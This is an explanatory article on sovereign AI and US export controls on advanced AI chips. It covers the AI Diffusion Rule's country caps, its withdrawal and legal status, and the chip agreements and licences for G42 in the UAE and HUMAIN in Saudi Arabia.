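# Sovereign AI and US chip export controls: the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf agreements

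## What sovereign AI means and how US export law reaches it

Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is building a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that it will be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States once complete. G42, a state-linked Abu Dhabi company, is leading the work on Emirati land, but the US Commerce Department decides which companies in the UAE may receive advanced AI chips without a licence. It lists these companies in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July.

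Export controls are laws that set which goods may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", roughly the capacity to build and run AI with infrastructure, data and models they control. The chips they need come mostly from US companies. How much control such a country has over its own AI depends on what "sovereign" means and on what US law requires of chip buyers.

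### What the phrase covers

The phrase "sovereign AI" owes much of its popularity to Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the US company that designs the leading AI chips. He began promoting it in late 2023, according to The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a post by Lee on Nvidia's blog, defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Huang's case for it was partly economic. In remarks that appear in VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories*, he argued that countries cannot afford to send their knowledge and culture abroad and then buy them back as somebody else's AI.

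The UAE government publicly endorsed the idea. Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO*, reports that Huang told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision." He gave that vision as the reason the country was building large language models and gathering computing power. Three months earlier, the US had begun requiring Nvidia to get a licence to send its most powerful chips to the UAE.

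The trouble with these definitions is the word "own", which can mean at least three things:

- **The computing is in the country.** Lee's examples of sovereign AI include a supercomputer that Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, planned to build in Italy. Fastweb belongs to Swisscom, and the Swiss government owns most of Swisscom. So the machine is Italian by address and, at the top of the chain, mostly Swiss by ownership.
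- **The country owns the computing**, through the state or through national companies. Lee describes some governments running AI clouds with state-owned telecoms providers or utilities, while others sponsor private local firms. Scaleway, a French company with a French parent, was building a machine in France with 1,016 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which meets both the test of location and the test of ownership.
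- **The country needs no other state's permission.** NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* comes close to this when it describes national models that run on local infrastructure, "subject only to local laws". That phrase is about models and data. It would be hard to write it about the chips underneath them.

A state can own every server in a building on its own soil and still need a foreign government's consent to buy more or to move the ones it has. Export controls can require permission for those purchases and moves, though they mostly leave ownership and location alone.

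Some writers in Washington use the word in an even thinner sense. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends privacy-preserving technology to meet partner countries' "sovereignty" concerns. It also recommends better access to AI applications, so that fewer countries want frontier-scale computing of their own. Privacy-preserving technology could settle a worry about who can read a country's data, but it would not change who decides whether the country gets more chips.

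### Why the US has leverage

Egan points out that governments can control computing power far more readily than algorithms, because it is physical and comes through a narrow, specialised supply chain. AI know-how, by contrast, spreads easily as people change jobs and developers train new models on existing models' answers.

US companies were also by far the dominant exporters of AI hardware at the start of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. China was still stockpiling and smuggling in Western chips to meet its own demand. A Gulf government that failed to get US approval in 2024 therefore had no second supplier of similar size. That could change, and the controls might speed up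 the change. Egan notes that a Chinese state fund is putting close to $100 billion into the domestic chip industry, and that even close US allies have begun calling for non-US computing.

The US position in the chip market alone would give Washington a say over a chip's first sale, and US law extends that say to what happens afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the US government to regulate exports from the US, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. Under that authority, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses.

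According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the EAR apply to all items of US origin "wherever located", to foreign products with more than a set share of controlled US content, and to certain foreign products that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. The last category is important for AI chips because Nvidia designs its processors in California but factories in Taiwan make most of them. Under the foreign-direct-product rule, US law covers these chips even if they ship straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi and never enter the United States.

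### One shipment, step by step

Most trade needs no licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead with a transaction unless the regulations specifically require permission. Exporters check whether they need permission by following the bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*.

Suppose that in the middle of 2024 a US supplier sells 1,000 top-end data-centre AI chips to a cloud company in Abu Dhabi.

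1. **The item.** The supplier finds the chip's entry on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods under control. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. The supplier may classify the chip itself or ask BIS to do it, but if it gets the answer wrong it still needs whatever licence the correct answer would have required.

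2. **The destination.** The EAR sort countries into groups. The licence requirement for these chips covers groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that are also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. Countries are in D:1 because of national security concerns, in D:4 because of missile technology, and in D:5, which includes China, because of a US arms embargo. In 2024 the UAE is in D:4, so the chips need a licence. (It is also in group B, whose members may use several standing permissions for other goods. The EAR can treat one country as friendly and risky at the same time.)

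3. **The recipient.** The supplier checks the buyer and the eventual users against US lists of restricted parties. It also has to find out who owns the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates.

4. **The end use.** Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, require a licence even for goods that could otherwise travel freely. If the buyer's plans include one of them, a clean result at the earlier steps does not help.

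5. **Exception or licence.** A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if the exporter meets set conditions. One exception covers weaker data-centre chips, along with powerful chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres. It does not cover the 1,000 chips in this order. So the supplier applies to BIS for an export licence, a permission for a particular item and recipient. For an Emirati buyer without a Chinese parent, officials start from a presumption of approval. With a Chinese parent they start from a presumption of denial.

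6. **Conditions.** A licence may carry terms, and breaking one is a violation in its own right, which no licence exception can excuse. Nobody may knowingly sell, move, service or even use a chip in connection with a violation. A company also cannot go on relying on a licence once it has notice that BIS has suspended or revoked it.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a US-origin item stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) however many times it changes hands. US export law therefore still applies to chips after BIS has licensed their export and they have arrived, whereas in most trade the seller's government has no further role after delivery.

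If the Abu Dhabi company sends 200 of the chips to a sister data centre in Saudi Arabia, that is a re-export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it sells 200 to another firm in Abu Dhabi, that is an in-country transfer, which the Bureau's *Transfer (in-country)* defines to cover any change of end user or end use within the same country. The definition can therefore apply to chips that never move, for instance if the owner switches them from commercial work to a defence project. The licence requirement covers movements "to or within" the listed countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so the company would need US authorisation in each of these cases unless its original licence already allowed the change.

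A foreign company that ignores these rules risks civil penalties and the loss of its right to receive US exports. Losing that right is probably the greater threat to a firm whose business plan depends on next year's chips. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The rules bind people and companies, but they do not by themselves stop a chip from running. They also work best on physical goods. Renting out computing time over the internet moves no chip across a border, and that gap helps explain how the Gulf came under the controls.

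### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

BIS created the two chip codes on 7 October 2022, and at first the licence requirement that came with them applied to China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency argued that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. It also pointed to China's policy of merging civilian and military research, which makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. Officials were to review most applications under a presumption of denial. (BIS moved certain chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).)

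The 2022 rule left an obvious loophole. A Chinese company could not easily import the chips, but a buyer in another country could, and might then pass them on. Moving controlled chips to a user whom the US has not approved is called diversion. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials also worried that Chinese institutions were using chips remotely through overseas cloud services and building data centres abroad behind shell companies.

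A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, widened the licence requirement from China and Macau to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended the foreign-direct-product rule to match. Exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia now needed licences, though neither country was the target. The UAE was covered through D:4, a list based on missile concerns. BIS justified the extension by a "potential diversion concern", which is a weaker claim than a finding that Gulf buyers had passed chips to China. The presumption of approval for countries outside D:5 is consistent with BIS wanting to review the sales more than to stop them.

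The same rule partly addressed the cloud problem. It added the headquarters test to stop a Chinese company from buying chips for servers in a third country and training its models there. The test does not cover a Chinese customer who rents time on an Emirati company's chips. In that case, whom the Emirati company accepts as customers matters more than who owns it.

Many companies that commented on the 2022 rule had warned that foreign manufacturers might design US parts out of their products if those parts brought too much paperwork. BIS kept the rule but required US exporters to print the control codes for items under the rule on their invoices, so that firms further down the supply chain would know the items were controlled.

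Under the written rules, then, an Emirati company with no Chinese parent could expect approval. In practice, G42 got its chips only after months of negotiation. By the Carnegie Endowment's account, the company gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Those terms went well beyond tracking chips, because they determined which shares an Emirati company could hold and whose equipment it could run. Washington could ask for them because G42 had no alternative supplier.

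The Biden administration and Microsoft both considered the deal a success because it drew an important country away from Chinese suppliers, but most of those involved found the process exhausting. Several dozen countries were now under the same requirement, and officials doubted they could negotiate with every country one buyer at a time. They spent much of 2024 working on a standard system to replace parts of that process.

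## The AI Diffusion Rule: country caps, withdrawal and what stayed in force

BIS published the standard system in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set a numerical limit on how much AI computing a friendly country could have, which the US had not done before. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May, so nobody had to follow its new requirements. Parts of the text still determine who needs a licence.

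### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence for top data-centre chips going anywhere in the world, then lifted or softened that requirement for most buyers, depending on where they were and where their ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The regulations use lists of countries to set these terms, and most commentators call the resulting groups tiers.

The top group had 18 members besides the United States. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, lists them as Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 countries in western and northern Europe. A new licence exception let a company based in one of these countries buy unlimited chips if it had no parent company outside the group, so an Emirati company's data centre in Paris would not have qualified. The buyer also had to certify that it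 would not pass the chips to prohibited users, or rent them to outsiders to train the most advanced models.

China, Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes still faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle group. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states were also in it, despite their support for US security policy. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), US officials believed that none of these governments had yet adopted US-style controls on chips and computing power.

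### What 790 million TPP buys

For each country in the middle group, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP comes from a simple multiplication:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

The regulations count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and use whichever number format gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast on them. Dividing 790,000,000 by 15,800 gives 50,000 chips. CSIS uses a slightly more exact figure for the H100, gets 49,901 chips, and puts their cost at roughly $1.25 billion.

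The cap was a three-year total, not an annual quota, and chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap, and then under a "policy of denial". Since the allocation was first come, first served, CSIS expected governments to start deciding which of their companies got chips.

Newer chips use up the cap faster because each one has more computing power. The same 790 million TPP allows about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power allowed stays the same, but it becomes a smaller share of what a leading AI company would be using by the time those chips are in use. CSIS's description of the cap as shrinking is therefore a little misleading.

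The cap was tiny for a Gulf state. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in The National (2025) that a 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million B200s, or 500,000 per gigawatt. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) uses roughly the same figure. At that rate, the UAE's entire national allocation would have filled about 44 megawatts of a 1-gigawatt site. According to CSIS, G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, were already planning 5 gigawatts across the Middle East.

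### Getting past the cap

BIS set the country cap as a starting allowance, and the rule included several ways to exceed it. The table converts each limit into B200s and compares it with a 1-gigawatt site of 500,000 chips.

| Route | Limit in TPP | B200s, roughly | Share of a gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | 790 million | 22,000 | 4% |
| Country cap, doubled | 1.58 billion | 44,000 | 9% |
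| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 740 | 0.1% |
| One national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 44,000 | 9% |
| One national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 141,000 | 28% |
| One universal operator | 7% of its own total | varies | varies |

A government could get up to double the cap by giving the US government assurances. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could also receive about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. BIS applied that limit to the ultimate parent company so that a company could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries.

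The rule gave bigger allowances to data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance, called validated end users. A company from the middle group could become a "national" operator, with its own allocation, on top of the country cap, in each country where BIS approved it. The limit was per company, so four separate Emirati operators could in principle have filled a gigawatt site by 2027.

But the conditions were demanding. A national operator would have had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, give BIS a list of its customers twice a year and allow inspections. Its government would have needed an arrangement with the US, and BIS could have revoked the company's status if either side ended it. The security rules also required procedures to prevent "seizure of chips", which is awkward for a state that wants computing under its own control,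 because the state is one of the parties that could seize them.

"Universal" status was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. One authorisation let them build in most of the world, as long as they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Under the 7% cap, a universal operator filling a gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi by itself would have needed the equivalent of more than 7 million B200s worldwide. Several US cloud companies could have shared a site more easily.

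CSIS thought the difference between the two kinds of status would push middle-group countries towards US cloud companies. Owners usually borrow to build data centres, so an owner still waiting for national status would have a strong reason to lease the building to a US company that could install chips immediately. The UAE would then have hosted computing owned by US companies.

### The control on model weights

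BIS also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The new licence requirement covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights are public, and closed models less capable than the best public one.

BIS extended the foreign-direct-product rule, described above for chips, to model weights. If a lab in Abu Dhabi had trained a closed model above the threshold on US-controlled chips, US law would have applied to the weights. The lab could have kept running the model, but sending the weights abroad or to another company in the UAE would have required a licence, which BIS would have refused by default.

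A middle-group country could probably reach the threshold of 10^26 operations with computing at home, although CSIS doubted it. If its government put its entire allocation of 50,000 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, they would complete that many operations in about two months. That may be why BIS, in addition to capping chips, barred approved operators from training controlled models outside the top group without permission. These operators could still run such models there and do limited fine-tuning.

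So the rule allowed a middle-group country to own a lot of computing power and use it for most purposes, but gave it much less freedom to develop a leading closed model and use that model as it chose.

### The argument over the rule

BIS designed the rule to spread US AI while keeping the training of the most advanced systems close to home. It warned in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that more capable models could help people build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS also believed that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A cap would help even if officials missed individual smugglers, because there would be fewer spare chips in the world to divert.

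Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, supported the rule in a comment to the government in April 2025 but wanted parts of it tightened. It asked BIS to lower the amount that middle-group buyers could get without a licence, because smugglers could exploit small orders, and called for more money for enforcement. It was also open to letting countries with secure data centres buy more chips if their governments reached agreements with Washington.

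Nvidia had called the rule misguided when it came out in January. One of its complaints was that the government would be controlling hardware already common in gaming PCs. This was a weak point, because BIS had kept its exception for chips not meant for data centres, and it covered every country outside the embargoed group. Nvidia's broader claim, that limits on foreign sales would weaken US companies against their competitors, was more serious. (Neither company was a neutral party. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with some of the people who might buy them.)

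Many governments in the middle group objected simply to being placed there. The defence was that the group came with a presumption of approval and ways to get more chips. That defence was fairly good for the Gulf, where buyers already needed licences. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the clarity and to do well at winning national status. The defence was weaker for countries such as Malaysia, which had been importing chips freely and was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026. The rule also did not specify what a country had to do to join the top group, and CSIS recommended adding clear requirements.

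Frustrated buyers would probably not have turned to China in large numbers in the short run. CSIS estimated that Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. CSIS also cited a projection that China would make only 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of 2025, and domestic demand would come first. A Gulf government planning a gigawatt site for 2027 could not have filled it from that supply.

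The objection gets stronger over a longer period, because each restriction gives rich buyers a reason to pay for alternatives, which do not have to match Nvidia. CSIS imagined middle-group countries building their own mid-range system with simpler chips and openly available models, many of them Chinese. The rule's exemption for open models would have made that easier. I would not treat this as a decisive case against having any cap, since the appeal of an alternative depends heavily on how tight the cap is, and BIS planned to review the allocations each year after 2027.

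### Withdrawal without repeal

CSIS and Gibson Dunn expected the Trump administration to keep much of the rule. But two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced the rule's rescission in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Officials argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. Commerce promised to formalise the rescission in a regulation and to replace the rule later.

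A year later, it had published neither. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the episode in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO noticed that the web version of the press release used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF used "initiated". Commerce told GAO that "initiated" was correct and that the framework would stay in the regulations until the department finished writing a new rule.

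GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026) six days later.

The law firm Pillsbury warned that no legally valid action excused companies from complying, while Baker McKenzie, another law firm, thought the procedural fault did not change the position of companies exporting under the older provisions. In practice, Baker McKenzie's view looks right for now, because BIS decides whom to pursue. But a buyer in Poland or Malaysia is relying on an enforcement policy that BIS could change without writing a new rule.

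### What BIS still enforces

In January 2025, BIS moved its 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, as it applied to the most powerful chips, into the same paragraph as the rule's new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS later stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the older one still applied.

Companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country still need a licence for advanced chips, wherever they operate, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

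BIS allows "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already have "until further notice". Baker McKenzie points out that the agency did not define "bona fide". The allowance matters to operators that bought chips in the mistaken belief that they needed no licence, but it does not cover new purchases.

The July 2026 rule for the UAE contains the fullest statement of what remains in force. According to the Federal Register, the worldwide licence requirement is still in the regulations, but BIS enforces it only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with parents in D:5 countries or Macau. The UAE has a separate arrangement. A Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore buy the chips without a licence, but the same paragraph of the regulations prevents a Chinese-owned company in the city from doing so.

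Licence requirements now cover roughly the same countries as in 2023. Saudi buyers, for example, still need a licence, as they did before the diffusion rule. The withdrawal freed the Gulf from the cap, but it also removed the published terms on which a Gulf company could have expected approval, which left more to negotiation.

### The search for a replacement

Commerce sent a draft replacement for review within the government on 26 February 2026. Press reports described requirements that would have grown with the size of the purchase, and a demand that foreign buyers invest in the United States. Tom's Hardware noted that the 2025 rule had never required such investment, and reported that Commerce confirmed it was working on new rules but denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. In July, BIS was still relying on its press release and the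 May guidance to explain which parts of the old rule it enforced.

The administration has put more effort into promoting sales. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, and Commerce asked for public comments on it that October in the Federal Register (2025). Under the programme, groups of US companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security for foreign customers, and the government can support these packages with finance and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls, so a Saudi customer that chose one would need a licence for its chips.

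## The UAE and Saudi agreements and the chip licences that followed

After the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, the UAE and Saudi Arabia sought chips through agreements between governments, and then through licences for particular companies. After an agreement, the Commerce Department still has to license the chips, the supplier has to deliver them, and an operator has to put them into use in a data centre. The number of chips tends to fall at each step. In November 2025 HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, announced that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Commerce approved 35,000 later that day.

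### G42's break with China

US officials had been wary of G42 for years. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm that had spied on journalists and activists. G42 also held stakes in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

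A senior G42 representative told CSIS's researchers that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese firms in November 2023. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), however, reported that, according to people familiar with the talks, G42 had reached an understanding with BIS that year that it would cut back in China or face possible penalties. G42 also told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion of Chinese hardware, though a good part of that had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen the Huawei equipment being removed.

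Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 for a minority stake and a board seat. The deal came with a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security and export controls. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

CSIS gives several reasons to doubt that G42's break with China was complete. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company under Sheikh Tahnoun's oversight. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of G42's data-centre business as of 2021, was still working with Huawei. China also never complained in public about losing G42 as a customer, which CSIS thinks could point to a quiet understanding. This is weak evidence, since Beijing could have had many reasons for staying silent. The transfer to Lunate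 is more troubling because it suggests that the Emirati state moved its Chinese investments without giving them up. For the safety of the chips, though, the equipment in the data centres matters more than who holds shares in ByteDance, and G42 does seem to have acted on the equipment.

The Biden administration reportedly licensed Nvidia H100s for the UAE in late 2024, for a site that Microsoft would operate.

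### The May 2025 agreement and the campus

On 15 May 2025, two days after Commerce announced the end of the diffusion rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest clouds, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and agreed to work with the US to check who the customers were.

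*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reported that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep a fifth of them, and the rest would go to US companies. A year's quota would use about a gigawatt of power, so five years of imports would fill the five-gigawatt campus. Patel and colleagues called the quota "guaranteed", but G42 still had to wait for a licence.

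The UAE also agreed to invest in the United States, reportedly matching every dollar it put into the campus. Public evidence for that exact ratio is thin. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, one of the companies working on the campus, saying Gulf states are ready to "reinvest dollar for dollar" in US construction. If the ratio holds, the first gigawatt alone, which will cost $30 billion, commits the UAE to investing another $30 billion in the US.

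That first gigawatt is Stargate UAE. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* confirms that the deal also includes Emirati money for OpenAI's US data centres. It presents the project as the first in a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Such coordination is hard to reconcile with the third meaning of sovereignty, needing no other state's permission.

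### The November 2025 approvals

G42 started building before it had the chips. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) noted that work was well under way in October 2025, while US export rules for the best chips were still undefined. Patel and colleagues had expected Microsoft and other US cloud companies to be first in line, and the first licences Commerce issued that autumn did go to US operators.

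On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's top chips at the time, for each of G42 and HUMAIN (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list. It said only that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance, which suggests that some details were still open. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) credited "sustained engagement" between the UAE and US governments.

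By Nvidia's specifications, each GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. This excludes the higher figure Nvidia advertises for sparse data, which the US measure ignores. Multiplying by the bit length, 4, gives 60,000 TPP. The same calculation for 8-bit numbers gives only about 40,000, so the 4-bit figure applies.

So 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP, counting each as a single chip. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two AI chips to an ordinary processor, and counting modules would double the total. Commerce probably meant single chips, since it wrote of "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The table treats every chip in the various plans as a GB300 and compares the totals with the diffusion rule's cap of 790 million TPP per country.

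| | AI chips | TPP | Multiple of old country cap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One November 2025 approval | 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 | 70 MW |
| The same, counting modules | 70,000 | 4.2 billion | 5.3 | 140 MW |
| G42's reported share per year | 100,000 | 6 billion | 7.6 | 200 MW |
| UAE's reported total per year | 500,000 | 30 billion | 38 | 1,000 MW |
| HUMAIN's plan | 600,000 | 36 billion | 46 | 1,200 MW |

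One Emirati company therefore got permission for 2.7 times the basic three-year allowance that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the whole UAE. But this comparison makes the approval look more generous than it was, because the rule would also have let a pre-approved national operator have up to 5.06 billion TPP by 2027, more than twice what the company got. Under the rule, no Gulf company could have come near the 30 billion TPP in the announced plans.

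### The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi

On 8 May 2026, almost six months after the approval, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that the first batch of advanced chips had reached the UAE (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). He did not say how many.

Those chips are for a campus whose opening date has slipped. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, told a conference that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). By June the target was the end of the year, as TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. In late October G42 was still promising 2026 without naming a date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). (The UAE Embassy puts the capacity due in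 2026 at 500 megawatts, which doesn't fit with G42's own figure.)

*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on 18 November 2026, lists the site at zero megawatts and projects 200 in December. The zero is an estimate because the newest satellite image is a year old. Epoch AI bases the December date partly on a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, that ran more than a year late.

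Epoch AI also estimates that the first phase will have as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, or roughly 100,000 GB300s. G42's November approval would cover about a third of that if Commerce counted individual chips. The rest would need to be covered by US operators' licences or later permissions, including the July 2026 rule for approved Emirati companies.

The war that began in February 2026 has affected the later phases more than the first. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces issued a threat that named Stargate UAE and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials now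 expect to spread the campus across the country. They are considering air defences and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase is likely to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned, with the details under continuous review.

### HUMAIN's plans and its chips

Saudi Arabia's approach has been more scattered. It launched HUMAIN in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund, its main state investment fund. Aramco, the state oil company, now holds 49%, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). HUMAIN began with several US suppliers. Patel and colleagues list plans for up to 500 megawatts of AMD equipment, worth about $10 billion, and another 500 megawatts from Nvidia over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Amazon's cloud business signed a $5 billion agreement,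 and the chip designer Qualcomm signed a non-binding agreement.

By November 2025 HUMAIN's Nvidia plan had grown from an original order of 18,000 chips to 600,000. The approval for 35,000 chips was enough for the original order but covered only about 6% of the larger plan. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for his AI company, xAI, in partnership with HUMAIN.

HUMAIN's first AMD systems went live in August 2026. Having AMD as a second supplier protects HUMAIN against shortages and high prices at Nvidia. It offers much less protection against US export restrictions, because AMD is also a US company and its most powerful AI chips fall under the same controls.

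In October 2026 HUMAIN and Nvidia announced a smaller programme of up to 84 megawatts, with around 27,000 chips. Hancock reports that it will start in the fourth quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), which leaves 34 for other users.

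By simple count, 27,000 chips would fit within the November approval, but Commerce set the limit in GB300 equivalents. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the programme moves to Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. Each of those more powerful chips would presumably use up more of the limit.

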